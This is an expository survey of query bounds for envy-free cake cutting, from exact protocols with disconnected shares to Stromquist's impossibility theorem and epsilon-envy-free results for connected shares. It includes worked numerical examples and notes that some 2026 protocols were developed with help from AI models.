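Ye and Bai need only a polynomial number of partial allocations. They first ensure that every advantage in every saved allocation is either tiny or large compared with the leftover. If an advantage falls in between, its owner cuts the leftover in repeated rounds until the advantage is large by comparison. This takes a limited number of rounds because the advantage was not tiny at the start. An agent accepts a piece if her own is better by a tiny amount or not at all, and rejects it if her own is better by a large amount.

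An allocation can help agent i gain on agent j if it contains a piece that i rejects and j accepts. Each pair that needs such an allocation must get a separate one. With four agents there are 12 ordered pairs, and the protocol saves 12² = 144 allocations. Whenever only 1 to 11 of the remaining allocations can help some pair, the protocol sets those allocations aside and later helps that pair in another way. This happens at most once per pair, so the protocol sets aside at most 12 × 11 = 132 allocations and keeps at least 12. Any pair that the remaining allocations can help then has at least 12 to choose from. The protocol can therefore go through these pairs one by one and give each an allocation that no earlier pair has taken.

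Pairs without a helpful allocation get extra cake from the leftover. If agent j rejects every piece that agent i rejects, and others too, the protocol gives i the larger extra piece, which gives i an advantage over j. Agent j still doesn't envy i, because she already has a large advantage over i from an exchange. In the end, agents who accept and reject exactly the same pieces form a class. One class stays to divide the leftover, and the others leave.

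The protocol uses n^O(1) · 2ⁿ queries in total. The factor 2ⁿ comes entirely from the trimming subroutine, which takes up to about m · 2ᵐ queries for m agents. Ye and Bai started from a protocol that OpenAI's GPT models had developed for them, whose query count has an exponent that grows like 2n². That count was so high largely because the protocol kept exponentially many allocations, which pruning made unnecessary.

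A month later, *Cutting a Cake For Human Consumption* (Psomas, 2026) gave a protocol with a short, elementary proof. The protocol's bound of 2^O(n log n) queries is worse than Ye and Bai's, but its division of each round into trimming, reassignment and repair was a model for the polynomial protocols that followed.

### Paying off envy with cake

Repair removes small amounts of envy by giving agents extra cake. Suppose agent 1 values two shares S and T at 10 and 6, and agent 2 values them at 9 and 7. Giving S to agent 1 and T to agent 2 yields the largest total value, 17, but agent 2 envies agent 1 by 2. If we add to T a piece that both agents value at 3, agent 2 values her own share at 10 and S at 9, while agent 1 still prefers S, at 10 against 9. If agent 1 had T and agent 2 had S, no extra piece that both value equally would work, because agent 1 would need at least 4 more and agent 2 would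 become envious if T gained more than 2.

Daniel Halpern and Nisarg Shah had studied such compensation in the form of money. Compensating agents with cake is harder, because a piece worth 3 to one agent may be worth 8 to another. Mackenzie and Suzuki give each agent compensation that is exactly right by that agent's own valuation, and limit the errors that arise because other agents value the same cake differently. Their protocol estimates the values from randomly chosen points of the cake, tries a repair and checks the result exactly. If the result fails the check, the protocol discards it and tries again with new points. A repair attempt succeeds with probability above 0.98, and the protocol never outputs a division with envy.

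This was the first protocol with a polynomial bound for all valuations, about n³⁰ queries in expectation. Besides the large exponent, another obstacle to using it is the bound on a single repair attempt, which for four agents contains (2²²)²⁴, or about 10¹⁵⁹.

Farhadi and Hajiaghayi reduced the expected number of queries to O(n¹² log n) in November 2026. Their protocol runs for at most about n² rounds, because each round adds a new pair of agents in which one dominates the other. A round takes a constant number of attempts on average. Each attempt samples on the order of n⁹ log n points, and all n agents evaluate the cake at each point. Aziz reports that Mackenzie and Suzuki lowered their own bound to about n⁵ in a research note of 12 November.

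### Halving the list of candidates

Aziz eliminated the exponential number of queries without using randomness. In the three-agent example, his protocol reaches the same partial allocation as Selfridge and Conway's but divides the trimming differently. It hands out nearly all of the trimming in three parts that differ by at most 1/216 of the trimming's value to any agent. At most 1/72 of that value remains. Agent 2 had an advantage of 1 over agent 1. The unequal parts can reduce this by less than 0.01, and she values the new leftover at less than 0.03, so she now dominates agent 1. The same holds for agent 3. Agents 2 and 3 can therefore leave, and agent 1 can take the rest.

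Trimming is the step that takes many queries when there are many agents. The pieces must shrink just enough to remove envy, and at least one must stay whole. Every shortened piece must also tie with a piece that an earlier agent holds, as the shortened right third ties with the middle third for agent 2. If every stretch of cake has some value to everyone, only one set of shortened pieces meets these conditions. If the assignment of pieces to agents were known, a protocol could work out the lengths with few queries. But there are n! possible assignments, and earlier protocols searched through the possible orders using exponentially many queries.

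Aziz's protocol follows all n! candidate assignments at once. Each candidate gives an estimate of the value that every agent will end up with, and a correct candidate's estimates are never too low. The protocol takes the median estimate for each agent and tests these medians. If they pass, they are the true values. If they fail, the test identifies an agent whose median is too low. Every correct candidate has a higher estimate for her, so the protocol can discard all candidates at or below that median, which are at least half of the total. With eight agents there are 40,320 candidates, and 16 tests are enough.

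The candidates require different queries, but the protocol rounds these queries to shared points so that one table of answers works for every candidate. A test then takes O(n⁴) queries. One trimming takes about n log n tests, or O(n⁵ log n) queries, and there are up to n² rounds of trimming and repair. The total is O(n⁷ log n), the bound in Aziz's main theorem. A variant in the appendix groups the rounds that have the same cutter and needs only O(n) trimmings, which gives the O(n⁶ log n) bound in the abstract. A computer-checked proof accompanies the main theorem.

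The query count does not include calculation. Implemented directly, the protocol may take on the order of n! operations, up to polynomial factors, because it keeps an estimate for every candidate. Mackenzie and Suzuki's randomised protocol also has a polynomial bound on expected calculation, so a protocol with a better query bound is not necessarily faster to run.

### Settling each comparison once

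With n agents and n shares, a protocol must settle n² comparisons, one for each pair of agent and share. Aziz's protocol guarantees only one new domination per repaired round, and each round trims pieces for every agent still taking part, so later rounds may repeat queries about comparisons that earlier rounds had covered. *Tight Deterministic Bounds for Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (December 2026) gives a protocol that settles every comparison permanently. It uses O(n) queries per comparison on average, though a single comparison may take many more, for a total of O(n³). Eleven contributors produced the protocol with OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra.

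The accounting combines four ideas:

- **Prices.** An assignment with the largest total value comes with a price for each share, such that every agent prefers her own share once she subtracts the prices from the values. In the example with S and T, a price of 3 for S and 0 for T works, which is why a payment of 3 to the holder of T removed the envy.
- **Payments in cake.** After that payment, each agent prefers her own share by 1. If the remaining leftover is worth at most 1 to each of them, both now dominate each other. The December protocol uses payments in this way to turn a numerical margin into permanent domination.
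- **Short certificates.** Connect each agent to the shares she would accept. The resulting graph is matching-covered if it is connected and every connection belongs to some assignment in which everyone gets an acceptable share. Ye and Bai's exchanges rely on the same property. A few connections are enough to prove it. With 40 agents, 78 connections besides each agent's own share always suffice, out of a possible 1,560. The contributors bound the work by counting such short certificates.
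- **Cubes of group sizes.** The contributors measure progress by adding up the cubes of the sizes of the groups. When a group of a + b agents splits into groups of a and b, this sum falls by 3ab(a+b).

The sum of the cubes of the group sizes fits the desired average exactly. If 40 agents split into groups of 10 and 30, the sum falls from 64,000 to 28,000, a drop of 36,000. The split separates 300 pairs of agents, or 600 comparisons counting both directions, so the drop is 60 per comparison, which is one and a half times the size of the original group. If the number of queries in every step is at most a constant times the drop, the whole protocol uses O(n³) queries, because the sum starts at n³ and never becomes negative. This holds whether the groups split evenly or lose one agent at a time.

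| Date | Protocol | Agents | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| early 1960s | Selfridge and Conway | 3 | at most 14 |
| 1995 | Brams and Taylor | any number | finite, but no bound in n |
| 2015 | Aziz and Mackenzie | 4 | about 580 |
| 2016 | Aziz and Mackenzie | any number | tower of six n's |
| 2018 | Amanatidis and colleagues | 4 | 171 |
| 2023 | Sokolov | any number | roughly n to the power 8n² |
| September 2026 | Ye and Bai | any number | n^O(1) · 2ⁿ |
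| October 2026 | Psomas | any number | 2^O(n log n) |
| October 2026 | Mackenzie and Suzuki, randomised | any number | about n³⁰ expected |
| November 2026 | Farhadi and Hajiaghayi, randomised | any number | O(n¹² log n) expected |
| November 2026 | Mackenzie and Suzuki's note, randomised | any number | about n⁵ expected |
| November 2026 | Aziz | any number | O(n⁶ log n) |
| December 2026 | *Tight Deterministic Bounds* (eleven contributors, with GPT-6.2 Astra) | any number | O(n³) |

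Ignoring logarithms, doubling the number of agents multiplies n³⁰ by about a billion, n¹² by 4,096, n⁶ by 64 and n³ by 8.

### What randomness might still save

The deterministic protocol of December 2026 has a better bound than all three randomised ones, and its bound holds on every run instead of on average. This bound and the lower bound of Farhadi and Hajiaghayi put the query complexity of randomised protocols between n² and n³.

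The randomised protocols of 2026 use random points to make payments accurate enough, but Aziz's protocol and the December protocol do not need them. A protocol that beats n³ would probably have to use randomness for something other than making payments accurate.

### What the lower bounds leave room for

Farhadi and Hajiaghayi's protocol uses up to about n¹⁰ log n queries for each of the n² comparisons, Aziz's n⁴ log n, and the December protocol about n. By the n³ lower bound, no deterministic protocol can average below order n queries per comparison. Most of the work in the earlier protocols was therefore unnecessary, including the tower of saved allocations and the exponential search for the right trims. The unlimited shrinking in Brams and Taylor's protocol was also unnecessary, since an exchange can produce a large enough advantage.

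A protocol can ask all n agents to evaluate the cake at every new boundary, even agents the boundary may never concern, and still stay within the order of n³ queries if it creates only about n² boundaries. It also cannot avoid querying the same agents many times.

It is less clear whether a protocol needs domination. All the bounded protocols for four or more agents in the table rely on it, but the lower bounds on queries don't assume any particular method, so they would also apply to a protocol that never sets cake aside.

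For small groups, the known protocols may use far more queries than necessary. Every deterministic protocol needs at least n(n−1) queries, or 6 for three agents and 12 for four. Selfridge and Conway's three-agent protocol uses up to 14, and the four-agent protocol of Amanatidis and colleagues uses up to 171.

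## Envy-free shares in one piece each: no finite protocol

Deterministic protocols can achieve exact envy-freeness with O(n³) queries if shares may consist of many intervals, and proportionality with O(n log n) queries even if every share is connected. An envy-free division with connected shares always exists, but for three or more agents no protocol can always find one with finitely many queries, even if the number of queries may depend on the valuations.

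### Why such a division exists

Walter Stromquist and Douglas Woodall proved in 1980 that a connected envy-free division always exists. *Rental Harmony* (Su, 1999) presents a later proof by Forest Simmons. With three agents, the lengths of the three pieces add up to 1, so every way of cutting the cake corresponds to a point in a triangle. Simmons divides this triangle into many small ones and assigns their corners to the agents so that each small triangle has one corner per agent. Each agent then names the piece she would choose at each of her corners. At each corner of the large triangle one piece is the whole cake, and along each side one piece is empty, so nobody chooses it. Sperner's lemma, a 1928 result in combinatorics, implies that the three agents choose three different pieces at the corners of some small triangle. These corners represent three almost identical divisions. As the triangles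 shrink, a sequence of them converges to a single division in which each agent can have a piece she likes best.

*Envy-Free Cake-Cutting for Five Agents* (Filos-Ratsikas, Latifian and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter proof for three agents. The proof places the right-hand cut at a point m. Each agent has a point that splits the cake to the left of m into two parts she values equally, and the left-hand cut goes at the middle of these three points. Whichever agent takes the piece to the right of m, the other two can share the remaining pieces without envying each other. When m is 0, all three agents want the piece to the right of it, and when m is 1, none does. At some m in between, nobody strictly prefers that piece, but at least one agent likes it as much as her favourite of the other two. She takes it, and the division is envy-free.

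Both proofs are constructive up to the last step, which takes a limit or relies on a continuous change reaching an exact value. At a 2007 workshop, Steven Brams asked whether a finite protocol could replace this step for three agents and two cuts. Stromquist (2008) proved in *Envy-free cake divisions cannot be found by finite protocols* that none can.

### Three valuations that allow only two cuts

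Stromquist's proof uses valuations for which only one pair of cuts allows an envy-free division. Suppose three agents value the thirds of the cake as follows, with the value spread evenly within each third.

| Agent | Left third | Middle third | Right third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Cutting at 1/3 and 2/3 allows two envy-free divisions. From left to right, the pieces can go to agents 1, 2 and 3, or to agents 3, 1 and 2. In both divisions, each agent receives a piece they value at 0.35 and values no other piece more.

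No other cuts work. If one cut moves so that the middle piece gets wider, and the other cut doesn't make it narrower, agents 1 and 2 both accept only that piece. If one cut makes it narrower and the other doesn't make it wider, no agent accepts it. Otherwise, both cuts move in the same direction. Suppose they move right, to 0.36 and 0.68.

| Agent | 0 to 0.36 | 0.36 to 0.68 | 0.68 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
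| 1 | 0.378 | 0.334 | 0.288 |
| 2 | 0.328 | 0.336 | 0.336 |
| 3 | 0.374 | 0.290 | 0.336 |

Agents 1 and 3 both want the left piece, so one of them will be envious.

The same happens whenever both cuts move to the right. Agents 1 and 3 then prefer the left piece to the right one, so agent 2 has to take the right piece. Let a and b be agent 2's values for the strips that the first and second cuts passed over, respectively. The right piece is worth 0.35 − b to her and the middle piece 0.35 − a + b, so she accepts the right piece only if a is at least 2b. For agent 1, the value of the left piece exceeds that of the middle one by twice her value for the first strip minus her value for the second. Agent 1 would therefore accept the middle piece only if she valued the first strip at most half as much as the second, whereas agent 2 values it at least twice as much.

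Stromquist rules out such a disagreement by keeping every agent's value per unit of width strictly between √2/2 and √2, or about 0.71 and 1.41. In the example it lies between 0.9 and 1.05. Agents 1 and 3 would therefore both accept only the left piece, agent 3 by a wider margin. The case where both cuts move left is symmetric, with agents 1 and 2 exchanging roles.

Stromquist calls such valuations a rigid measure system. The general definition replaces 0.35 and 0.30 with t and s, where t is between 1/3 and 1/2 and 2t + s = 1. The required cuts can also be in other places.

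### How the adversary moves the cuts

The protocol can find the cuts in the first table by asking agent 1 for her 0.35-point and her 0.70-point. To prevent this, the adversary changes the valuations whenever an answer would coincide with a required cut.

Suppose the first query is for agent 1's 0.35-point, and she truthfully answers 1/3. The adversary keeps her valuation but raises t to 0.351 and lowers s to 0.298. The required cuts are now at agent 1's 0.351-point and 0.702-point, about 0.3343 and 0.6689. The adversary then changes the valuations of agents 2 and 3, only within 0.05 of the old cuts at 1/3 and 2/3, so that agent 2 values the three new pieces at 0.298, 0.351 and 0.351, and agent 3 values them at 0.351, 0.298 and 0.351. Every agent's value per unit of width stays between 0.84 and 1.12. Agent 1's answer is still correct, but 1/3 is no longer a required cut.

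The same move works after any number of queries. There are only finitely many marks and none lies on a required cut, so there is some distance between the required cuts and the nearest mark. The adversary makes all its changes within that distance of the required cuts, so every earlier answer stays correct. It can do this even though Stromquist gives the protocol extra information by having all three agents reveal, after each mark, how much they value the cake to its left.

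This defeats any bounded protocol, since the adversary only has to keep it from finishing within its maximum number of queries. Defeating a protocol that is finite but unbounded requires one fixed set of valuations on which it never finishes. Stromquist constructs these valuations as a limit. The adversary confines its successive changes to ever smaller neighbourhoods, so that the value to the left of any given point changes only finitely often, and keeps t away from 1/3 and 1/2. The valuations then converge to a rigid measure system, and the protocol never marks the cuts that this system requires.

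Stromquist compares the protocol to someone who must guess an arbitrary real number and learns only whether each guess is too high or too low. A protocol that goes through all the rational numbers α and asks every agent for her α-point runs forever if t is √2/4, about 0.354, because all the values that lead to the required cuts are then irrational.

The theorem also holds if the protocol can mark points it has calculated itself. It covers randomised protocols that must always stop, because fixing the coin tosses of such a protocol would give a finite deterministic one. This argument does not cover protocols that only have to stop with probability 1. For more than three agents, Stromquist uses a similar table in which each agent values two pieces at t and all the others at s.

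The proof is consistent with Selfridge and Conway's finite three-agent protocol because that protocol can give an agent two separate pieces. The proof also does not apply to connected proportional division. In the first table, each agent needs only 1/3 and can get 0.35, so the cuts can move slightly and still give every agent enough.

### Why moving knives escape the theorem

There are procedures for connected envy-free division among three agents, but they use continuously moving knives. Stromquist published the first in 1980. A referee moves a sword across the cake while each agent moves a knife that halves the part to one side of the sword, and the middle knife marks the second cut. The three-agent proof of Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues uses essentially the same idea, starting from the other end of the cake.

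Julius Barbanel and Steven Brams later gave a simpler procedure in *Cake Division with Minimal Cuts*. Each agent marks the point with a third of her value to its right. The agent with the rightmost mark also marks her 1/3-point, which divides the cake into three pieces she values equally. The other two value the right piece at no more than 1/3, so each has a favourite among the left and middle pieces. If their favourites differ, everyone can have a favourite piece and the procedure ends. Otherwise there are two cases:

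- Both want the left piece. The sword moves left from its right-hand edge, and the first agent keeps a knife at the point that halves the rest of the cake by her valuation.
- Both want the middle piece. The sword moves left from its right-hand edge, and the first agent keeps a knife at the point where the left piece is worth as much to her as the piece to the right of the sword.

The piece that both agents want shrinks as the sword moves. They call stop as soon as one of them likes another piece equally well. She takes that other piece, her rival takes the contested one, and the first agent takes the remaining piece. The first agent values the two uncontested pieces equally, and at least as much as the contested one.

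In the example, agents 2 and 3 share the rightmost mark at about 0.6825. If agent 2 takes the first agent's role, her other mark is at about 0.3651, and agents 1 and 3 both want the left piece. When the sword reaches 1/3, agent 2's knife reaches 2/3, agent 1 is indifferent between the left and middle pieces, and agent 3 is indifferent between the left and right pieces. The procedure therefore finds the cuts that no finite protocol is guaranteed to find.

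It can do so because the agents compare pieces at each of the sword's infinitely many positions. The call to stop signals an exact coincidence between several valuations, whereas an Eval or Cut query returns a single number about one agent's valuation.

Not every moving-knife procedure has this extra power. Lester Dubins and Edwin Spanier's procedure for proportional division is last diminisher with a moving knife in place of the agents' marks. Brânzei and Nisan (2017) report in *The Query Complexity of Cake Cutting* that, of the well-known moving-knife procedures they discuss, queries can exactly reproduce only this one.

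In Austin's procedure, one agent moves two knives along the cake so that the part between them is always worth exactly 1/2 to her, and a second agent calls stop when that part is also worth 1/2 to him. No bounded protocol can find a piece that both agents value at exactly 1/2.

### Allowing a little envy

Stromquist's theorem holds only for exact envy-freeness. If each agent may value another share above her own by up to ε, a finite protocol is easy to design. In Brânzei and Nisan's protocol, every agent divides the cake into cells she values equally, about 8/ε of them for connected shares. The protocol then searches along the marks for a division with envy of at most ε, which requires no further queries. For three agents and ε = 0.01, this takes about 2,400 queries.

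A search that narrows down the cuts step by step should need far fewer queries, on the order of log(1/ε). Brânzei and Nisan proved that no deterministic protocol can improve on this order. Their adversary has to keep a whole interval around each required cut free of marks, not just the cut itself, because a mark close to the cut may now be good enough.

The adversary starts by revealing the following values, with two gaps of width 0.01 where the cuts ought to go.

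| Agent | 0 to 0.34 | First gap, 0.34 to 0.35 | 0.35 to 0.67 | Second gap, 0.67 to 0.68 | 0.68 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.35 |

Cutting at the edges of the gaps leaves too much envy. With cuts at 0.35 and 0.67, for instance, every agent values one of the outer pieces at 0.36 and nobody values the middle piece above 0.35, so whoever gets the middle piece has envy of at least 0.01. More generally, Brânzei and Nisan show that if each gap is worth k to everyone, any connected division with both cuts outside the gaps leaves some agent with envy of at least k/100.

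A query whose answer lies outside both gaps leaves this structure intact. If the answer falls inside one, the adversary chooses two new gaps, one inside each old gap, that avoid the answer and are 1/100 as wide. Suppose the protocol asks agent 1 for her 0.355-point. The adversary answers 0.345, in the left part of the first gap, and places the new first gap to the right of that point. It also reveals enough values to restore the original pattern.

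| Agent | 0 to 0.34667 | New first gap | Between the gaps | New second gap | 0.67353 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35667 | 0.0001 | 0.35667 | 0.0001 | 0.28647 |
| 2 | 0.28740 | 0.0001 | 0.35620 | 0.0001 | 0.35620 |
| 3 | 0.35740 | 0.0001 | 0.28500 | 0.0001 | 0.35740 |

Each agent values two of the large pieces equally and the third less, in the same arrangement as before, so the adversary can answer the next query in the same way. Most of the proof is checking that, whichever agent the protocol asks and wherever her answer falls, suitable values exist that keep every agent's value per unit of width within Stromquist's limits.

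After q queries, each gap is still worth at least 0.01/100^q, and every available division has envy of at least 0.0001/100^q. Getting envy down to ε therefore takes at least on the order of log(1/ε) queries. The constant is small, with a lower bound of only one query for ε = 10⁻⁶ and eight for ε = 10⁻²⁰, so the bound is useful for its growth rate rather than its exact values.

The bound also holds when a protocol may evaluate and cut the cake anywhere, rather than having to make its final cuts at earlier marks, as Mackenzie and Suzuki (2026) point out in *Nearly Settling the Complexity of Connected ε-Envy-Free Cake Cutting*.

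### Replacing the moving knife with binary search

Brânzei and Nisan match the lower bound for three agents by simulating Barbanel and Brams's procedure. Their protocol tests individual sword positions instead of following the sword as it moves, and keeps track of an interval in which the sword would have to stop. Both rivals want the contested piece when the sword is at the right end of this interval, and neither wants it when the sword is at the left end.

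In each round, the first agent marks the point that divides the bracket into two parts she values equally, and then the corresponding position of her knife. The two rivals evaluate the cake at both points. If some assignment of the three pieces leaves envy of at most ε, the protocol stops. If not, the sword must stop further left when both rivals still want the contested piece, and further right when they don't. Each round takes two Cut queries and four Eval queries.

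For the valuations in the first example and ε = 0.01, agent 2 again moves the second knife. The bracket initially runs from 0 to 0.3651.

| Round | Sword | Agent 2's knife | Do agents 1 and 3 both want the left piece? | Smallest possible envy with these cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.185 | 0.603 | no | 0.213 |
| 2 | 0.278 | 0.643 | no | 0.080 |
| 3 | 0.324 | 0.663 | no | 0.013 |
| 4 | 0.345 | 0.673 | yes | 0.017 |
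| 5 | 0.335 | 0.668 | yes | 0.003 |

Five rounds take 30 queries, and the opening marks and evaluations take another eight, for a total of 38. The method that divides the whole cake into cells takes about 2,400.

The bracket halves in value for the first agent, but with arbitrary valuations a rival may have most of her value inside it. Even when it is worth less than ε to the first agent, the rival's preferences may change abruptly within it. By then, though, the first agent tolerates any position of the cuts within the small intervals still under consideration, so the protocol can fix one cut and search for the other, using a rival's valuation to halve the interval. This second search also takes O(log(1/ε)) queries, so the total is O(log(1/ε)) however concentrated the agents' values are.

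Brânzei and Nisan extend the method to a class of moving-knife procedures that includes all those known at the time. They describe the knives' positions as continuous functions of time and the stopping rule as a quantity that changes sign when the knives should stop. Binary search over time then finds an approximate stopping point. If the numbers of agents and knives are fixed and the agents' values per unit of width have fixed positive lower and upper limits, O(log(1/ε)) queries are enough. A lower bound growing faster than log(1/ε) for such valuations would therefore rule out any moving-knife procedure in this class.

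### What a designer can give up

A designer who wants an envy-free division for three or more agents has to give up connected shares, exactness or discrete queries. With disconnected shares, three agents need at most 14 queries, but when the cake is land, an heir may get two separate plots. Moving knives keep the shares connected and make the division exact in theory, but in practice the agents would have to judge several pieces at once while the boundaries move, and stop at precisely the right moment.

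Exactness is probably the easiest requirement to give up when three people divide land or time. If they tolerate envy of a millionth of the cake's value, the first search takes at most 19 rounds, or 114 queries, and any remaining envy is likely to be smaller than the errors in their valuations. Approximation can take many more queries with more agents, because the number grows as a power of 1/ε for seven or more.

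Other ways around the theorem change the problem itself. Brânzei and Nisan note that exact connected division is possible for special classes of valuations, such as polynomials, where finitely many answers can determine an agent's whole valuation. If some cake may be left undivided, a bounded protocol can give each of three agents a connected, envy-free share worth at least 1/3 to her.

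## Nearly envy-free shares in one piece each: five agents against seven

Stromquist's theorem no longer applies once agents who want connected shares accept a small amount of envy, ε. For three agents, the number of queries grows like log(1/ε) as ε shrinks. Brânzei and Nisan's method of dividing the cake into small cells works for any number of agents and, when that number is fixed, takes on the order of 1/ε queries. The gap between these rates is large, as the following values show (without constant factors).

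| ε | log₂(1/ε) | log₂²(1/ε) | ε^(−1/3) | 1/ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 20 | 397 | 100 | 10⁶ |
| 10⁻¹² | 40 | 1,589 | 10,000 | 10¹² |
| 10⁻²⁴ | 80 | 6,356 | 10⁸ | 10²⁴ |

Brânzei and Nisan conjectured that even four agents need on the order of 1/ε queries. Hollender and Rubinstein's *Envy-Free Cake-Cutting for Four Agents* (2023) disproved this with a protocol whose number of queries grows like log²(1/ε). In November 2026, Mackenzie and Suzuki solved the case of five agents and proved that for seven or more, the number of queries needed grows as a power of 1/ε. They report that AI systems developed the proofs under their direction and that the proof checker Lean verified the main query theorems.

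| Agents | Enough | Necessary |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 queries, with no envy at all | 2 queries |
| 3 | O(log(1/ε)) | Ω(log(1/ε)) |
| 4 | O(log(1/ε)) | Ω(log(1/ε)) |
| 5 | O(log²(1/ε)) | Ω(log(1/ε)) |
| 6 | O(1/ε) | Ω(log(1/ε)) |
| 7 or more | O(1/ε) | Ω(ε^(−1/3)) |

### Four agents

Hollender and Rubinstein's protocol starts with agent 1, who divides the cake into four pieces she values equally. If this allows no envy-free assignment, the cuts can move so that her favourite pieces gain value while one of two conditions holds:

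- Agent 1 has three equal favourites, and at least two other agents count the remaining piece among their favourites.
- Agent 1 has two equal favourites, and each of the remaining pieces is a favourite of at least two other agents.

Let α be agent 1's value for her favourite pieces. The movement can continue, with α rising, until it reaches an envy-free division. It must reach one, because no division with α = 1 meets either condition. The protocol runs a binary search over α instead of following the cuts, and tests at each step whether some division with that α meets the conditions.

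The logarithm is squared because each test contains its own search. Mackenzie and Suzuki avoid this nesting by considering only divisions in which two different agents can take the two middle pieces as favourites, and each of the other two agents has a favourite among the end pieces. These divisions form a curve along which the left end piece grows and the right one shrinks, so each agent switches from preferring the right end piece to preferring the left one exactly once. Finding the four switching points takes four searches, and at most four more searches lead to a suitable division. With 20 steps per search, eight searches in a row take 160 steps, while one search nested in another takes 400. The resulting O(log(1/ε)) bound is the best possible up to a constant factor.

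### Five agents: two pieces settled, three to balance

With five agents, Mackenzie and Suzuki again settle two pieces first. The pieces are numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. Each agent marks where piece 2, given its left end, would have to end to be worth as much to her as her favourite among pieces 1, 4 and 5. She also marks where piece 3, given its right end, would have to begin to match that favourite. The protocol considers only divisions in which the second mark from the left for piece 2 coincides with the second mark from the right for piece 3, and the cut between the two pieces lies at that point.

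Then at least two agents like piece 2 as much as any of pieces 1, 4 and 5, and at most one likes it more. The same holds for piece 3. Two agents can therefore take pieces 2 and 3 as their overall favourites, and each of the other three agents has an overall favourite among pieces 1, 4 and 5. If these three favourites are different, the division is envy-free.

A division has four cuts, and the condition on the marks determines two of them from the other two, so we can picture the divisions as points in a square. On each side of the square at least one piece is empty, and no agent wants an empty piece.

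| Side of the square | Empty pieces | Number of the three agents who want pieces 1, 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| bottom | 1 and 4 | 0, 0, 3 throughout |
| right, going up | 4 | from 0, 0, 3 to 3, 0, 0 |
| top, going left | 5 | from 3, 0, 0 to 0, 3, 0 |
| left, going down | 1 | from 0, 3, 0 to 0, 0, 3 |

The protocol searches for demands of 1, 1, 1. Subtracting 1 from each demand leaves three numbers that add up to 0, so they describe a point in a plane, with the target at the origin. One trip around the square takes this point once around the origin. The number of turns around the origin is called the winding number.

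If we cut the square in half, the winding numbers of the two halves add up to that of the whole, because trips around the halves follow the shared edge in opposite directions. So at least one half also has a nonzero winding number. The protocol keeps that half and repeats the step until the cell is tiny. The demands at the cell's corners still surround the target, so a weighted average of the four assignments gives each piece to about one agent. By Hall's theorem, a standard result on matchings, the protocol can then give each agent a different piece that is a favourite of hers at one of the corners. Little envy remains because the corners represent almost the same division.

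To choose a half, the protocol must determine how demand changes along the shared edge. On a horizontal line through the square, piece 1 gains value from left to right, piece 4 loses value and piece 5 stays the same. Each agent's preference between any two of these pieces changes at most once, so there are at most 15 changes across the five agents. Between two changes, each agent's favourite among the three pieces stays the same. Two supporters for each piece would require six agents, so with five, some piece has at most one. Demand for that piece never exceeds 1, and after a tiny correction for the case where it equals 1, the point stays on one side of the target and cannot travel around it. The protocol therefore only has to locate the changes, which takes O(log(1/ε)) queries per line. It needs O(log(1/ε)) lines, for a total of O(log²(1/ε)) queries.

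Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues independently found another five-agent protocol, using ChatGPT 6 Astra. It starts from a cut at a point m and grows four pieces, one from each end of the cake and one from each side of m. It chooses their lengths so that, whichever agent leaves, the other four can share the pieces without envying each other. The pieces grow until the gap to the left or right of m closes.

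As in their three-agent proof, moving m from 0 to 1 leads to a division in which nobody strictly prefers one particular part, here the right-hand gap, but one agent likes it as much as any other part. She takes it, and the other four agents take one piece each. Because she likes the right-hand gap that much, it cannot be empty, so the left-hand gap must have closed and no cake is left over.

A binary search over m turns this proof into a protocol with O(log³(1/ε)) Eval queries. It also works when an agent's valuation is not additive, provided that enlarging an interval never lowers its value to her and given a known limit on how fast her values change. Mackenzie and Suzuki obtain the same bound for such valuations. Their log² bound applies to additive valuations and requires no limit on how concentrated an agent's value is.

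### A path that takes many probes to follow

The lower bound for seven agents starts from a search problem that does not involve cake. Each of N layers contains N points, and a hidden path visits one point in every layer, starting from a known point in layer 1. Probing a point shows the previous and next points on the path, or that the point is not on the path. The task is to find the last point.

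Following the path takes N−1 probes, and no deterministic method can guarantee success with fewer. Whenever a method probes the last revealed point, the adversary reveals one more, chosen from the unprobed points of the next layer. It answers every other new probe by saying the point is not on the path. After N−2 probes, at least two points in the last layer could still be the end of the path. With 1,000 layers there are a million points, and finding the end takes 999 probes.

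Mackenzie and Suzuki build seven valuations from such a path, so that every connected ε-envy-free division reveals the path's end. If each query also reveals only a few points of the path, a protocol with few queries would find the end with fewer probes than the search requires.

### Two curves that have to cross

In 2016, Aviv Adler, Constantinos Daskalakis and Erik Demaine posed the problem that links the path to the cake. In a square, a red curve runs from the bottom left corner to the top right, and a blue curve runs from the top left to the bottom right. The curves must cross, and the task is to find a crossing by asking where each curve is at chosen times.

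In *On Cutting Cakes and Crossing Curves*, Hollender, Maystre and Risse (2026) proved the first lower bounds for this problem and applied them to three agents with identical valuations. In their construction, the first cut gives a time at which the red curve is at (R₁, R₂), and the second gives a time at which the blue curve is at (B₁, B₂). The three pieces are worth about R₁ + R₂, R₁ + B₂ and B₁ + B₂. Agents with identical valuations avoid envy only if these sums are nearly equal. The first two sums then give R₂ ≈ B₂, and the last two give R₁ ≈ B₁, so the curves nearly meet.

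These valuations are not monotone, so an agent may value a larger interval less. With such valuations, even three agents need a number of queries that grows as a power of 1/ε. When valuations are additive, moving a cut takes exactly as much value from one piece as it adds to the next, so the same construction does not work. Mackenzie and Suzuki need seven agents to encode the curves.

They draw the curves on a grid. The N² points of the path problem occupy consecutive places along the horizontal axis, layer by layer, and each curve normally runs from left to right along its own horizontal line. The red curve makes a detour at each point of the hidden path in an odd layer, and the blue curve does so in even layers. On a detour, the curve goes back to the place of the previous path point, crosses the other curve's line there, runs forward to the place of the next path point and crosses back.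 The curves do not meet at these crossings as long as the other curve has left its line for its own detour.

The last path point has no successor, so the curve assigned to it stays on its line, and the other curve's detour from the previous layer runs into that curve. The curves meet only there, and the horizontal position of the meeting point identifies the end of the path.

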